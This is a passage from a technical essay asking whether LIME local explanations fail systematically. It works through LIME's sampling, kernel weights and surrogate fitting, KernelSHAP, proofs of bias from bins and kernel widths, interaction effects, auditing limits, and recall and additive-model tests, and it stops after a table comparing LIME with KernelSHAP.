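# Do local explanations such as LIME fail systematically or only in a few cases?

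## How LIME explains a prediction, and what would count as failure

Many machine-learning models return a score without a reason. A classifier may give a loan application or a product review a probability calculated from a thousand decision trees or millions of network weights. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, usually by listing the parts of the input that raised or lowered the score, whereas a global explanation would describe the model's behaviour on all inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is among the best-known methods for producing local explanations. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the 2016 paper by January 2025.

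In one of the original examples, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, which looks fine. But LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. People want LIME to reveal faults like this, but that requires the explanation to be accurate. If the highlighted words had not moved the score, the user would be trying to fix a fault that the classifier does not have, and could not tell from the list of words that the explanation was wrong.

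### The algorithm

LIME is "model-agnostic", which means it can explain a black-box model, one that the user knows only through its inputs and outputs. To explain the prediction for a single input (the instance), LIME makes altered copies of it, collects the black-box model's scores for them, and fits a simple linear model (the surrogate) to those scores. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

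To make the altered copies, LIME needs a list of things to alter. Ribeiro and colleagues write $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the instance as the black-box model receives it and $x' \in \{0,1\}^{d'}$ for a simplified version in which each entry marks whether something a person can recognise is present. That is a word in text, or a superpixel (a contiguous patch of similar pixels) in an image. The explanation uses these entries even though the black-box model itself may run on word embeddings or colour channels. Tables of numbers have no natural "absence", so the standard software package, lime, by default cuts each numerical column into quartiles, and "present" means roughly "in the same quartile as the instance".

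LIME then draws perturbed samples, which are copies of the instance with some features removed at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the software does this for a document with $d$ distinct words. It picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, with each value equally likely, then picks $s$ of the words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. For images, it fills the removed patches with grey. The black-box model scores each perturbed sample $z$, and LIME fits a regression that predicts the score $f(z)$ from the zeros and ones of $z'$.

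Not all perturbed samples count equally. LIME weights each one by its closeness to the instance, with an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance (for example, cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a perturbed sample's weight falls with distance from the original input. The weighted samples make up the neighbourhood, and the explanation is "local" only in the sense that it is fitted to them.

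For text, Mardaoui and Garreau show that a perturbed sample's weight depends only on the fraction $t$ of distinct words removed. The weight is $\exp(-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2 / 2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width (0.25 by default in their notation). A document that has lost a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. Since LIME draws the number of deletions uniformly, the average sample has lost about half its distinct words. The default neighbourhood of a review therefore includes many texts that no reader would call similar to it.

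The fit itself is weighted least squares with a limit on length. Ribeiro and colleagues state the general objective as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $G$ is the class of permitted surrogates, in practice linear ones, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. Their penalty is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for anything longer. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would be intractable, so they use a shortcut. Lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of coefficients and so drives many of them to zero, selects the $K$ features, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.

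The lime software differs in small ways from the procedure in the 2016 paper. According to its documentation, it uses a stepwise search when the user wants six features or fewer, and otherwise fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest contributions. The final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly. By default, the software draws 5,000 perturbed samples for text and tables and 1,000 for images. A study that uses these defaults is therefore testing a slightly different procedure, which is worth remembering when results disagree.

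A close relative, KernelSHAP, runs the same kind of regression with other weights. It comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who wanted coefficients equal to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They proved that with $M$ features the right weight for a perturbed sample that keeps $|z'|$ of them is

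$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP in these terms, as a linear surrogate fitted by squared error to random on-off masks. Its kernel has a very different shape from LIME's. It is symmetric, so a sample that has lost all but one feature gets the same weight as a sample that has lost only one. With 15 features, either gets about 1,700 times the weight of a sample that keeps seven. The weight is infinite when all features are present and when none are, which forces the surrogate to match the black-box model exactly at both points. LIME has no such constraint. Lundberg and Lee, who were proposing a rival method, call LIME's choices heuristic. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) adds that the choice between the two kernels significantly changes how a model's non-linear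 effects are divided among the features.

### A two-word example

Take a review with two words, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the first and second word are present and 0 when they are not. The black-box model's score is 0.9 with both words, 0.8 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 0.1 with neither. The surrogate

$$g(a,b) = 0.1 + 0.7a + 0.1b$$

reproduces all four scores. Removing the first word costs 0.7 whether or not the second is there, and removing the second costs 0.1 whether or not the first is there. A model like this is additive, and for an additive model LIME has almost nothing to get wrong. The error is zero under any set of weights, so the kernel width makes no difference, and KernelSHAP arrives at the same three numbers.

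Now change one score. Suppose the model returns a neutral 0.5, not 0.1, when neither word is present. The effect of each word now depends on the other, which is what statisticians call an interaction. Deleting the second word from the full review lowers the score by 0.1, but deleting it when the first word has already gone raises the score by 0.3. No choice of three numbers reproduces all four scores any more, and the best compromise depends on the weights:

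| Version of the review | Black-box score | Surrogate, all four versions weighted equally | Surrogate, empty version ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| both words | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| first only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| second only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the best surrogate is $0.4 + 0.5a - 0.1b$, so the second word appears to count against the prediction. If the empty version carries no weight, the surrogate is again $0.1 + 0.7a + 0.1b$, and the same word appears to count in favour. Such sign changes also occur with real documents. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one document against the kernel width $\nu$, and it was negative at widths near 0.1 and positive at widths above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

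The coefficient of −0.1 is the average of the two effects, +0.1 and −0.3, so it correctly describes the word's average effect over all four versions. It is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know what would happen if they deleted that word from this review. The central claim of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, is that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices behind it, and that for LIME the main choice is which neighbourhood counts as local. That seems right, but the explanation can still mislead, because someone who reads "this word counts against the prediction" usually wants to know the word's effect in this review.

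### What LIME's authors warned about

Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They ask only that it correspond to how the model behaves near the instance, and they name two ways an explanation can fail to meet even this weaker requirement.

Their first warning is that the features may be unable to represent the model's reason for a prediction. Suppose a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole image, so an explanation based on the presence and absence of patches cannot represent it. The regression will still return coefficients, and the software will still highlight some patches. More perturbed samples or a better kernel width would not help, because none of the features corresponds to sepia tone.

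The surrogate is the other weak point. If the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, in their words, "there may not be a faithful explanation" among sparse linear ones. The altered two-word review is a small example of this.

They also proposed a safeguard: estimate how well the surrogate matches the black-box model on the perturbed samples, and show the user that estimate. They suggested that it could also guide a choice between types of surrogate, but left that to future work because linear explanations did well in their experiments, including a test of whether LIME recovers the features that simple classifiers actually use. The core fitting routine of the lime software returns an R-squared value, the share of the variation in the black-box scores that the surrogate reproduces, along with the surrogate's own prediction at the instance. But the documented options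 for the visual display cover only class probabilities, predicted values and the features themselves, so users who want to see R-squared have to retrieve it separately.

### Kinds of failure

An explanation can be bad in several ways, and a test for one may reveal little about the others. The easiest to measure is poor fit, where the surrogate's outputs lie far from the black-box model's scores on the neighbourhood. R-squared or root-mean-square error measures this gap, and many papers call a good fit "local fidelity". An explanation can also list the wrong features, omitting one that drives the prediction or including one that does not. It can list the right features but give them the wrong sign or size. Finally, it can be unstable, changing when the user reruns LIME on the same instance or alters the input slightly.

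An explanation is faithful if it is correct about which features drive the prediction and in which direction. A high R-squared is evidence of faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. In the altered two-word review, the equal-weight surrogate has an R-squared of 0.87, which most people would accept without checking further, but the second word's coefficient has the opposite sign to the effect of deleting it.

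A surrogate can also fit poorly at the instance itself. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require a surrogate to return the black-box model's exact score for the instance, a condition they call anchoring, and report that LIME "systematically deviates" from it. In the table above, for example, the equal-weight surrogate gives the full review 0.8 where the model gave 0.9. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower average error over the neighbourhood than their own anchored method, and they attribute this apparent advantage to LIME not having to match the model's score for the instance. An anchored surrogate can still give a word the wrong sign. KernelSHAP on the altered review gives $0.5 + 0.5a - 0.1b$, which returns 0.9 for the full review but still gives the second word a negative weight.

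LIME does not cause all of the instability in its explanations. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) distinguish misleading explanations, which include those unfaithful to the model, from contradictory ones, which conflict with each other. They note that a black-box model may itself change abruptly between two similar inputs, in which case faithful explanations of the two should differ. But when two runs give different explanations for the same instance, the model has not changed, so the difference comes from the random draw. Stability also does not imply accuracy, since fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes every run identical without making the explanation any more accurate.

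Knab and colleagues sort the published complaints about LIME into five categories. Locality issues occur when the perturbed samples do not represent the model's behaviour near the instance. Fidelity issues occur when the surrogate does not capture that behaviour, whether because of bad samples, an overly simple surrogate or unsuitable features. Stability issues are changes in the explanation between runs or under small changes of input. The remaining two, interpretability (users cannot make sense of the output) and efficiency (it takes too long), matter in practice but do not affect whether an explanation is true. Choosing the wrong features or giving them the wrong sign has no category of its own. These errors fall mostly under fidelity, where they are easy to miss if fit is reported as a single figure.

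By a count of the entries in the survey's table, 23 of the 48 LIME variants target fidelity and 20 target stability, including 11 that target both. This is evidence that many researchers ran into these problems, but weak evidence about how common the problems are, because a few bad explanations are enough to motivate a repair. Knab and colleagues found that about half the variants come without public code and that many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME, so it is hard to say how many of the repairs work.

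The four kinds of failure above are enough for measuring how often LIME misdescribes a model, though philosophers dispute whether an inaccurate explanation has failed if it serves its purpose.

### Three meanings of "systematic"

The word "systematic" hides a further ambiguity, and people who disagree about LIME are sometimes using it in different senses.

"Systematically" can mean "frequently", in which case LIME fails systematically if a large share of its explanations are wrong by some agreed standard. Establishing that requires a representative set of instances and a threshold for "wrong". An average score is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how many explanations fail, which a user would want to know. An average R-squared of 0.9 might come from a thousand explanations that all score 0.9, or from nine hundred that score 1 and a hundred that score 0.

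"Systematic" can also mean that failures are predictable from some property of the model or the input, such as strong interactions, long documents or membership of a particular group of people.

The statistician's meaning is bias. More perturbed samples cure some of LIME's errors and leave others untouched, and a result of Mardaoui and Garreau makes the distinction exact for text. They prove that as the number $n$ of perturbed samples grows, LIME's coefficients $\hat\beta_n$ settle around a fixed vector $\beta$, which depends only on the model, the document and the settings. If $\beta^*$ stands for the coefficients that would correctly answer the user's question, the total error splits in two:

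$$\hat\beta_n - \beta^* = (\hat\beta_n - \beta) + (\beta - \beta^*)$$

The sampling noise, $\hat\beta_n - \beta$, shrinks as $n$ grows, but the bias, $\beta - \beta^*$, remains however many samples are drawn. In the altered two-word review, the second word's coefficient would still be −0.1 after a million queries under equal weights.

These meanings are independent enough that a failure can be both rare and systematic. For example, a sentiment model might add up a score for each word, but reverse the contribution of "good" when "not" also appears. If two reviews in a hundred contain both words, and the user allows LIME enough features to list every word, the surrogate can match the model exactly on the other 98, where the model is additive. No linear surrogate can match it exactly on those two, however many samples LIME draws, and anyone who knows how the model works could find them with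 a text search. LIME therefore fails in only a few cases, but the failures share a cause and occur whenever the model reverses a word.

The opposite combination also occurs. A user who draws only 50 perturbed samples for a 300-word document has fewer observations than unknowns, and can expect bad coefficients on nearly every long document. These failures are frequent, and document length predicts them, but if the model is additive, a larger sample eliminates them. Evidence for one meaning is therefore not evidence for another. A proof that LIME is biased for some type of model does not establish how many real predictions the bias affects. If an experiment with few samples finds a high failure rate, the small sample could be the cause even without any bias.

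## What mathematical proofs show about LIME's errors

A linear model is a good way to test LIME for bias. It has no interactions and its coefficients already explain it, so any gap between those coefficients and LIME's output comes from LIME. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) carried out the first theoretical analysis of LIME by calculating its output for a linear model.

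The result is mostly favourable to LIME. As LIME draws more perturbed samples, each coefficient approaches a value proportional to the model's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that feature. A feature that the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features, and under some settings it is zero for a feature that matters.

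### How a kernel width can erase a feature

The analysis covers LIME for tables of numbers, with two simplifications. The perturbed samples come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ for feature $j$ and a common variance $\sigma^2$, and each sample $z$ has weight $\exp(-\|z-x\|^2/2\nu^2)$, which depends on its actual distance from the instance $x$. As in the lime software, the surrogate's only inputs are whether each of the sample's features lies in the same quartile bin as the instance's.

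For a linear model $f(z) = a_1z_1 + \dots + a_dz_d + b$, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient of feature $j$ tends to

$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of samples that fall in the instance's bin. The weighted samples follow a bell curve, and $\theta_j$ is proportional to the difference in the curve's height between the upper and lower edges of the bin. The formula is easier to read after some rearrangement:

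$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\big)$$

The two $m$'s are the feature's weighted averages over the samples inside the bin and over those outside it. So the coefficient is the slope multiplied by the difference between these averages, which depends on where the bin lies and how LIME weights the samples.

Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that had no effect on the output. With 10,000 samples and a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first feature a coefficient of about 11.4, the second about −4.1, and the others zero apart from noise. LIME picked out the right two features with the right signs, but a user would conclude that the first matters nearly three times as much as the second, when they matter equally. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

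The coefficient vanishes when the two averages coincide, however steep the slope. In this setting they coincide when the centre of the weighted samples sits exactly at the midpoint $c_j$ of the bin. With a narrow kernel the centre is close to the instance's own value $x_j$, and as the kernel widens it drifts towards the mean $\mu_j$. If the midpoint lies between the two, one particular width puts the centre on top of it:

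$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{x_j - c_j}{c_j - \mu_j}$$

If a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, an instance with the value 0.5 falls in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67, whose midpoint is 0.34. A kernel width of 0.69 then gives the feature a coefficient of zero, and any smaller width gives it a negative coefficient even though the feature raises the score. Because 0.5 is nearer the top of the bin than the bottom, most of the nearby samples outside the bin have higher values and therefore higher scores, so being in the bin is associated with a lower score.

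Garreau and von Luxburg produced the effect with their test model. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's coefficient went to zero but the first feature's did not, so the kernel was still wide enough to detect a feature. The effect does not require an unusual instance. With quartile bins and a normally distributed feature, the formula gives a critical width, at which the coefficient is zero, for any value in the outer half of either middle bin, or about 24% of values. Each value has its own critical width, though, so a user with one fixed setting would lose a feature completely only by chance. The user is more likely to be somewhat near the critical width and get a coefficient that is much too small.

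The same theorem shows that even when the black-box model is linear, the surrogate's prediction for an instance is the model's score at the weighted average position inside the instance's bin, rather than at the instance itself. Taking more samples does not close this gap, so the anchoring failure described earlier can occur even without interactions between features.

### The default settings for tables

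That analysis uses different weights from the lime software. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) repeats the work for the default weights, arbitrary bins and any black-box model with bounded scores. By default, a sample's weight depends only on how many of its features fall outside the instance's bins, not on how far they have moved. The average outside the bin is then the plain average over the other bins, whatever the kernel width. For a linear model, the width therefore has no effect on the coefficients and cannot reduce one to zero.

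The number of bins can change a feature's LIME coefficient, even to zero. Suppose a linear model uses a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10. LIME's default four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An instance in the top bin gets a coefficient of 10 times the model's slope, because 7.5 is 10 above the other three bins' average of −2.5. An instance one bin lower gets only 3.3 times the slope. With five bins, an instance in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero, because the other four bins have the same average as the middle one. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this case with a ten-feature linear model and a central instance, and every coefficient fell to nearly zero when they moved from four bins to five.

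Part of this is defensible. KernelSHAP also gives small coefficients to values near the average, because for a linear model it multiplies a feature's slope by the distance of the instance's value from the average. A feature at its average does not move the score away from the average score. But it is hard to defend letting a formatting choice, four bins or five, determine whether the explanation is blank.

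For models that are not linear, the closed form is simplest when the kernel is wide:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the instance's bin}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ outside it}\big]$$

This compares average scores over samples from the entire table. The default setting is close to this. Garreau and von Luxburg put the default width at $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, and at that width a sample that shares none of the instance's bins still gets 51% of the full weight. An explanation of one person's loan decision therefore depends heavily on made-up applicants who have nothing in common with that person.

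Any two instances in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model gives them very different scores. Crossing a bin edge can change the explanation completely. Small changes to the input thus leave most explanations unchanged but drastically change a few, depending on where the bin edges lie, and those edges are computed from the data rather than the model.

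Garreau and von Luxburg's most reassuring theorem is that if a bounded model ignores a feature, LIME's coefficient for that feature tends to zero, however non-linear the model is. The proof relies on LIME sampling each feature independently, so changing the bin of an ignored feature doesn't change the distribution of the other features or the model's average score. They checked the result with a non-linear regression on wine data that did not use the last six features, and LIME's coefficients for those six were zero up to noise.

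LIME's bins or weights can cancel the coefficient of a feature that the model uses, so a near-zero coefficient for an applicant's age does not prove that a lending model ignores age.

LIME makes a different error on decision trees, which divide the feature space into boxes and give each box a score. Suppose a model with two features returns 1 inside a single box, which is one LIME bin wide in each direction, and 0 everywhere else. An instance shares the box's bin on the first feature but is several bins away on the second, so no small change to either feature would alter its score. Yet with four bins and a wide kernel, the formula gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.25 and the second −0.08. The first coefficient is positive because sharing the box's bin on that feature raises the model's average score over the whole feature space.

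Garreau and von Luxburg call this an artefact and do not regard it as desirable. They add that it fades with more features, because an instance is then less likely to line up with a distant box. In this example, the coefficient falls by a factor of four with each extra feature that the box restricts. The error is predictable from the tree, but it may be negligible in a table with thirty columns.

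They advise keeping the kernel wide. At intermediate widths a coefficient can change sign, as one did in their wine example, and as the width approaches zero, all the coefficients approach zero too. A wide kernel gives steadier signs, but the explanation is then no longer local, although the L in LIME stands for "local".

### Word deletions in text

LIME needs no bins for text, since a word is either present or deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau show that if a model outputs 1 when a given word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. They also study linear models built on TF-IDF, a score that rises with a word's frequency in the document and its rarity elsewhere. For a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient is roughly 1.36 times the word's contribution to the model's score. The factor exceeds 1 because the model rescales each document to a fixed length,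 so deleting some words increases the values of the rest. The factor is about the same for every word, so LIME still ranks the words in the order of their contributions.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients settle near predicted values, but only with a number of samples that they acknowledge becomes unreasonable. That number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default width of $\nu = 0.25$, the second factor alone exceeds $10^{69}$. In their experiments, on documents of around thirty distinct words, the default 5,000 samples gave coefficients that clustered around the predicted values. The evidence that LIME gets close to these values in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

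### What interactions do to the coefficients

LIME's limiting coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of its limiting coefficients for each model. So if a model that depends only on which words are present is split into an additive part and an interaction part, LIME explains the additive part exactly when it can use every word, and all the bias comes from the interaction part.

Suppose a model gives a two-word review 0.9 if it contains both "must" and "see", and 0.1 otherwise. Let $a$ and $b$ mark the presence of each word. If all four versions of the review count equally, the best surrogate is

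$$g(a,b) = -0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b$$

The explanation gives 0.7 for the full review, 0.3 for either word alone and −0.1 for the empty review, so it differs from the model's score by 0.2 in every case. Its R-squared is 0.67. Deleting either word from the full review lowers the model's score by 0.8, but the explanation puts the effect at 0.4. That figure is the average of two true effects, since "must" adds 0.8 when "see" is present and nothing when it is absent.

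Taking more samples only brings the coefficient closer to 0.4, but changing the neighbourhood helps. If the empty review is given zero weight, the surrogate becomes $-0.7 + 0.8a + 0.8b$, which gets both deletion effects right but gives the empty review an absurd score of −0.7.

The understatement grows with the length of the phrase. The table again uses scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and weights all samples equally. Its last column comes from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for products of word indicators, in the limit of a long document.

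| Words that must all be present | True drop when one is deleted | Coefficient, each word kept with probability ½ | R-squared of that surrogate | Coefficient, LIME's text sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Mardaoui and Garreau count their formula in LIME's favour, and they are right about which words LIME picks out. In a ten-word document with a two-word phrase, the formula gives 0.39 to each word of the phrase and −0.01 to each of the others. The unused words don't get exactly zero because LIME first draws how many words to delete, so the presence of one word carries some information about the rest. The explanation identifies the right words but gets the size of their effect wrong, though the falling R-squared is at least a warning.

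Redundant words cause the opposite error. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them changes nothing. For a long review and a wide kernel, their formula still gives "food" a weight of about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each. These weights make sense as averages over versions of the review with many words deleted, but they would badly mislead someone who planned to edit a single word.

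### Opposite predictions, same explanation

LIME can also miss a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use the XOR model, which returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ. They ran LIME on the instances (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5), which the model puts in opposite classes. LIME gave both the same explanation, with an importance of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

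This is one reported run and not a theorem, but the wide-kernel formula shows the underlying problem. If positive and negative values are equally common, the score averages 0.5 for either sign of the first feature, and the same is true of the second. Both coefficients are therefore zero, even though the two features together determine every prediction. The 0.44 must therefore come from some asymmetry in that run's data or settings. In the symmetrical case R-squared is also zero, so a user who checked it would know that the surrogate had explained nothing.

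Dasgupta and colleagues use the example to show that LIME lacks what they call perfect consistency, which means that instances with the same explanation always get the same prediction. They prove that SHAP has this property, because its attributions add up to the model's score minus a constant, so anyone who knows the constant can recover the score. Perfect consistency is a modest requirement, because attributions can add up correctly even if they divide the score among entirely the wrong features.

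### Limits that no choice of settings removes

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats eight methods, among them LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients, as approximations of the black-box model that differ only in their neighbourhood and their measure of error. It derives a "no free lunch" theorem that no method performs optimally across all neighbourhoods, so changing LIME's neighbourhood cannot make it optimal for every neighbourhood.

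The "must see" review shows the trade-off. The surrogate with coefficients of 0.4 has the smallest total squared error over all four versions, 0.16, but its error over the three non-empty versions is 0.12. The surrogate with coefficients of 0.8 is exact on those three but has an error of 0.64 over all four. Neither surrogate is best on both sets. This conflict does not arise for additive models. The theorem therefore rules out a universal default, but it isn't specific to LIME and doesn't imply that explanations are usually bad.

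If errors are unavoidable for some models, it would help to detect them, but that can be very hard for an outsider. For example, a company might screen job applications and give each applicant a decision with an explanation, and a group of applicants might pool what they received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many decisions the group needs to tell whether the explanations match the model.

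They define a local explanation as a region around the instance together with a simple classifier that is supposed to agree with the black-box model there. Its local loss is the share of real cases in the region on which the two disagree. The auditor picks a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the fraction of instances whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. They chose a fraction because an average can hide a few very bad explanations.

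The difficulty is that checking a region requires other cases inside it. If a region covers one applicant in a million, a group of 10,000 will usually contain nobody else to compare. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. The main theorem states that for any auditing procedure there are a classifier and a set of explanations on which it gives a wrong estimate with probability at least one third, unless the number of cases exceeds roughly

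$$\frac{c}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c'\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of two error tolerances and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The proof assumes tolerances below 1/48, $\gamma$ below one third, $\lambda$ smaller than the square of one of the tolerances, and data in which at least one feature varies continuously. A matching result shows that a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, for fixed tolerances, is enough. Halving the regions therefore roughly doubles the work.

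With many features, the regions where a linear explanation is accurate can be very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation on a ball-shaped region either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

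It is debatable how far this applies to LIME. The lower bound uses box-shaped regions with a constant prediction in each, which resembles a different method, Anchors. LIME does not specify a region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say only that its output can be interpreted in a similar form. One candidate for LIME's region is the set of instances that fall in the same bins as the explained instance on every feature and therefore get the same explanation. If there were ten independent features with four bins each, that set would hold about one case in a million.

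The theorem also concerns only people who cannot query the model. The company itself, or a regulator with access, can score as many perturbed samples as it likes and measure the fit directly. For everyone else, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a perfectly consistent explainer and one no better than a coin toss can look identical on every finite sample, because no explanation appears twice. LIME's raw coefficients come close to this situation. In all six of their datasets, practically every test instance had a unique explanation, so there was nothing to compare and the estimated consistency was zero.

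### From conditions to frequencies

The closed forms describe a slightly simplified version of LIME. They omit the feature-selection step, which the software performs by default, and the ridge penalty, which Garreau and von Luxburg show is harmless at 5,000 samples and ordinary kernel widths. The analysis for tabular data also assumes that the features are continuous and that the instance lies within the range of the data. Under these conditions, the proofs show that LIME is statistically biased and identify the causes.

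The proofs do not establish how often trained models meet the conditions for these errors. If a model responds to a five-word phrase only when all five words are present, LIME's coefficient for a word is a seventh of the true effect or less, but no theorem establishes how many reviews depend on such a phrase. In their first analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg expected the flaws they had found in the linear case to worsen for more complicated models. But in their second, they expected the artefacts of decision trees to matter less in high dimensions, where the local variability of a complicated model would outweigh them. Both expectations are reasonable, and choosing between them requires measurements on actual models.

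## Tests on models whose workings are known

The most direct way to get such measurements is to write or train a model simple enough to read, work out which features drive each prediction, and then run LIME on the model as if it were a black box. It is hard to decide what should count as the right answer. Researchers have defined it as a list of features, a slope, a contribution to the score or a logical rule, and LIME does well by some of these standards and badly by others.

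### The 2016 recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced LIME. They took 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, each labelled positive or negative, and set aside 400 of each for testing. They trained two readable models on the rest, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, and limited both to at most ten words per review. For each review, LIME drew 15,000 perturbed samples and named ten words. They scored it by recall, the share of the words the model had used for that review that were among LIME's ten.

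On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words for both models and both kinds of review. Ten words picked at random from a review with 100 distinct words would recover about 10%. LIME also did much better on the trees than a greedy method that deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. Deleting one word often leaves a tree's output unchanged, so the greedy method often can't tell which word matters. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination. This fits the proofs that LIME understates the coefficients of interacting words but still ranks them above unused ones.

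LIME can have high average recall even if its explanations include many words that the tree ignored. If the tree used only four words for a review, LIME still named ten, so at least six were words the tree had ignored, but recall could be perfect. Recall also ignores the sign and size of the weight LIME gives each word. If the tree used the word "excellent", LIME would have scored just as well by listing it as evidence against a positive review.

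Since recall cannot exceed 100%, an average above 90% means that LIME missed half or more of the words in fewer than one review in five. The actual share could be anywhere from none to nearly one in five.

The set-up suited LIME because the models worked directly with words, which are what LIME deletes, and its explanations could include as many words as the models could use. Ribeiro and colleagues also drew three times the software's default number of samples and chose LIME's settings by cross-validation.

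### Contributions in additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, set a harder test, in which LIME also had to get the sign and relative size of each effect right. Their models add up separate functions:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j$$

Each function $f_j$ takes a group of features $D_j$, either one feature or a few that interact. Its output $C_j$ is that group's contribution to the prediction. These contributions are exact because they are the numbers the model adds up.

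To get comparable figures from LIME, Carmichael and Scheirer switched off its binning and multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value. Where a function takes two features, they added LIME's contributions for both and compared the total with $C_j$. This rule is generous because it doesn't penalize LIME for splitting an interaction wrongly between features. In the "must see" review, LIME gave each word 0.4, only half the effect of deleting it, but the two contributions add up to the correct joint contribution of 0.8.

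The main measure of error is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between LIME's list of contributions and the true list. It is 0 when all the proportions are right, 1 when the two lists are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If only one feature contributes to a prediction, an explanation at a distance of 0.5 could give an irrelevant feature 1.7 times the weight of the real one.

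They first generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, such as $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$. They conclude that explanations get worse as a model has more features, more interactions, and more features in each interaction. LIME's average distance fell as features were added, but this apparent improvement comes from missing cases. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, against 91% for KernelSHAP, and the many-featured formulas it did explain were the simpler ones. It typically failed where a formula was defined only on a narrow range of inputs and the perturbed samples were invalid.

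They then used real data to train generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks built to have the same additive structure. The table gives the average cosine distance from the true contributions.

| Data | Model | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
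| COMPAS (reoffending) | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
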